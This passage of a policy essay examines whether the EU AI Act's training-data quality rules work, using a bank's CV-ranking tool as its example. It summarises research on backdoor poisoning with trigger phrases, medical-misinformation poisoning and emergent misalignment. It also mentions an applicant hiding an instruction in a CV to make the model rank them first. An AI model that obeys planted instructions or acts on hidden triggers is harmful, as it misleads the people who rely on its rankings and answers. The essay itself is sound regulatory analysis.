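| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

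Steering means adjusting the model's internal activity while it writes. Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained only on C4, but under each treatment it was the less toxic of the two. Li and colleagues think that training on more abusive text makes a model represent toxicity more distinctly, so that later methods can suppress it with less damage to everything else. In support of this, they found that toxic text was easier to recognise from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan data.

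The benefit mostly levelled off or shrank once 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the data. Stronger steering reduced the score to 2.6 but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The models were very small by current standards and trained on fewer than 26 billion tokens, so the experiment does not support recommending 10 percent. It does show that cleaner training data does not always lead to a better-behaved product.

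This seems to contradict the success of filtering text about biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge because few documents contain it and a model cannot easily reconstruct it. A tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge, so a model can acquire it from many sources, and examples of rudeness may help the model learn what to avoid. The distinction is plausible but not absolute, because Tice and colleagues reduced a tendency by removing text, although adding text worked better.

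If the distinction is roughly right, the Maltese bank would benefit more from some data rules than from others. A rule that led developers to include more text in Maltese and about local certificates would probably improve the tool, which needs a source for that knowledge. But if a rule led them to delete prejudiced text, it might do little to reduce prejudice in the rankings, or might make that prejudice harder to correct.

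### Why a corpus can pass a percentage test and still be harmful

Regulators can most easily measure average quality, such as the share of documents with errors, but a very small share of the data can be enough to change a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that 250 planted documents could make a model write gibberish when the prompt contained a certain phrase, while it behaved normally otherwise. The planted text was 0.0035 percent of the tokens for the smallest models, when trained on the standard amount of data for their size, and 0.00016 percent for the largest, but the effect was about as strong.

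What mattered was the number of documents rather than their share. If k documents are enough and the corpus has N documents, their share is k / N. A corpus therefore passes a test that allows a share t of bad documents whenever

N > k / t

A corpus with 250 planted documents passes a limit of one bad document in a million if it has more than 250 million documents and no other flaws. The web portion of K2-V2 has 6.4 billion. A large enough corpus would also pass a stricter limit. The Chinese manual test is far looser, since a corpus of 10 billion documents can pass with 400 million failing ones, 1.6 million times as many as Souly and colleagues planted.

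Writing gibberish is a fairly mild fault, and other kinds of harmful behaviour may require more documents. In the experiments, 100 documents were too few. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. But when the researchers fine-tuned models to behave in a different harmful way, the number of documents again mattered more than their share of the data.

Training data can be poisoned without a secret phrase. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001 percent of the tokens in a popular corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet did as well as uncorrupted models on the standard medical tests. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 1 million of 100 billion tokens were replaced and that harmful content increased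 by 4.8 percent. The effect was modest, and the physician Babatunde Carew points out that the study used only one training data set. But a developer would be unlikely to find so little misinformation by sampling, and the standard tests would not have revealed its effect.

Many of Wikipedia's contradictions involve only dates that are wrong by a year. An error rate counts a wrong date and a dangerous dose of medicine equally, although the dose can do far more harm.

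Even documents that are bad in the same way can have unequal effects. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as incorrect medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much individual examples contributed to this effect. Training on one selection of 5 percent of the bad examples led to misaligned answers up to 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a different selection of the same size. A test that counts bad examples would give both selections the same result.

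Such effects may also be less stable than early studies suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. This result turned out to depend largely on a difference in answer length, a property that no legal definition of data quality mentions. Once the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

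Developers also screen data for harmful content, but Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found that data can pass this screening and still make a model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026).

Percentage tests remain useful for common flaws, such as garbled tables or documents in the wrong language, because a few garbled tables among billions of documents are unlikely to affect anyone. Article 10 does not set a percentage, so an authority could also ask a provider to look for rare but serious flaws. However, neither the authority nor the provider would have a reliable way to show that none remained.

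### Whether anyone can detect a breach

Shen and colleagues consider it extremely difficult for an authority to verify even a basic description of the training data from the finished model alone. An authority with access to the corpus would find large gaps and common errors, but would probably miss a few hundred influential documents.

It is also hard to prove that a flaw in the data caused a model's behaviour. The filtering experiments compared models that differed only in their data, but an authority has only one model. If that model ranks Maltese applicants badly, the authority cannot tell whether better data would have helped, or how much.

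In principle, it could have the developer train the model again on corrected data. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip for each of their models, which would cost €40,000 at an assumed price of €2 an hour. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A model the size of the larger Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need

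(70 / 6.9) × (15,000 / 550) ≈ 277

times as much, at a cost of about €11 million. No authority is likely to order this to settle a dispute about a recruitment tool.

An authority does not have to prove that the data caused harm, because a breach of Article 10(3) depends only on the data. It could fine a provider for a flawed corpus even if the model works well. But such a fine would do little for the applicants, and the provider might reasonably question its purpose.

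### Duties on inputs and duties on outputs

Legislators can also regulate what a system does and leave the choice of data to its provider. The AI Act already does some of this. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and Article 9 requires providers to test them against metrics chosen in advance. Article 55 also requires evaluations of the most advanced models. The table compares what checks on data and checks on behaviour can find.

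| Problem | Checking the training data | Checking the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no Maltese in the corpus | Easy with access to the data | Easy if somebody tests in Maltese |
| Prejudiced decisions in old applications | Possible by rereading applications | Possible, unless the test labels share the prejudice |
| Hidden prejudice against a dialect | Hard to predict from the text | Possible by comparing answers to matched texts |
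| Rare medical misinformation | Sampling will probably miss it | Standard tests can miss it, but screening answers catches much of it |
| Hidden trigger phrase | Sampling will almost certainly miss it | Ordinary tests will probably miss it |
| Use of private data without consent | Possible with good records | Usually impossible |

The main argument for duties on outputs is that the rankings affect applicants, whatever the corpus contains. The bank can test its tool without seeing the developer's data and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model. It would also find biases from sources other than pretraining, such as badly written instructions. If Li and colleagues are right, a duty on outputs also lets a developer keep unpleasant text that makes its model easier to correct.

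The weakness of output duties is that a test reveals only the faults that somebody thought to test for. The medical models that Alber and colleagues corrupted passed the standard tests because those tests did not look for the right errors. Checking every answer works better. Alber and colleagues compared the models' answers with a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7 percent. The share of alarms that were correct follows from these two figures:

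precision = (0.857 × 0.919) / (2 × 0.919 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

About one alarm in five was therefore false, which may be acceptable in a hospital if somebody checks each one. Recruitment has no equivalent database of established facts about who would be good at a job.

Input duties can prevent a problem before an expensive training run. Chen and colleagues chose filtering partly because it is hard to remove knowledge afterwards with existing methods without damaging other abilities. Prevention matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Their developers cannot monitor every answer, and users can remove safeguards added in post-training, so leaving something out of the corpus may be the only lasting protection. Looking at the data can also help explain a bad result. If the bank's tests show that the tool misjudges vocational certificates, somebody has to find out whether the corpus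 mentions them before deciding on a fix.

The two kinds of duty therefore complement each other, at least where the stakes are high. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not stop models from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt, but that a safeguard added after pretraining helped. Neither method stopped every attack they tried. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review of medical uses, concludes that test scores cannot be the main evidence of safety and recommends several layers of protection, including tests for misinformation and continued monitoring.

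The review adds that, for systems that read documents, instructions hidden in those documents are often a more urgent risk than corrupted training data. For example, a job applicant could hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to rank them first. No rule on training data would prevent this, but a test of the tool's behaviour might reveal it.

Requiring companies to both check data and test models costs more than requiring only one, and a company with a limited budget may spend it on whichever is easier to document. A bank that ranks CVs with a tool built on another company's model should probably put testing first, because it controls the tests and the link between the quality of the pretraining data and the rankings is uncertain. The bank has a much stronger reason to check its own fine-tuning data, which directly affects the rankings, and its own test data, which directly affects its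 ability to notice wrong rankings.

### Why the filtering experiments do not vindicate Article 10

The work on dangerous knowledge shows that removing a well-defined kind of text can change a model in a lasting way. Supporters of data regulation could cite it as evidence that rules on training data work, but Article 10 does not mention dangerous knowledge, and its general quality criteria do not imply that developers should remove it. A paper on how a virus spreads can be accurate and relevant to a medical purpose, and can help make a corpus complete. Under Article 10(3) alone, a provider of medical software would have more reason to keep the paper than to delete it.

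Targeted filtering fits more naturally in the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. The Code of Practice lists filtering training data as one way developers can reduce large-scale risks, but lets them choose other measures. To require filtering, legislators would have to specify what to remove, much as the Chinese standard does for prohibited content, and decide what to do about text with both harmful and beneficial uses. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that decision by using an existing set of test questions as their target. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question how precisely a filter can separate harmful from beneficial uses.

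No comparable experiment seems to have tested the general duty. Researchers would need to train one model on an ordinary corpus and another on a corpus made more representative, complete and accurate for a stated purpose, such as ranking job applicants. They could then give both models the same post-training and compare how they rank the same people.
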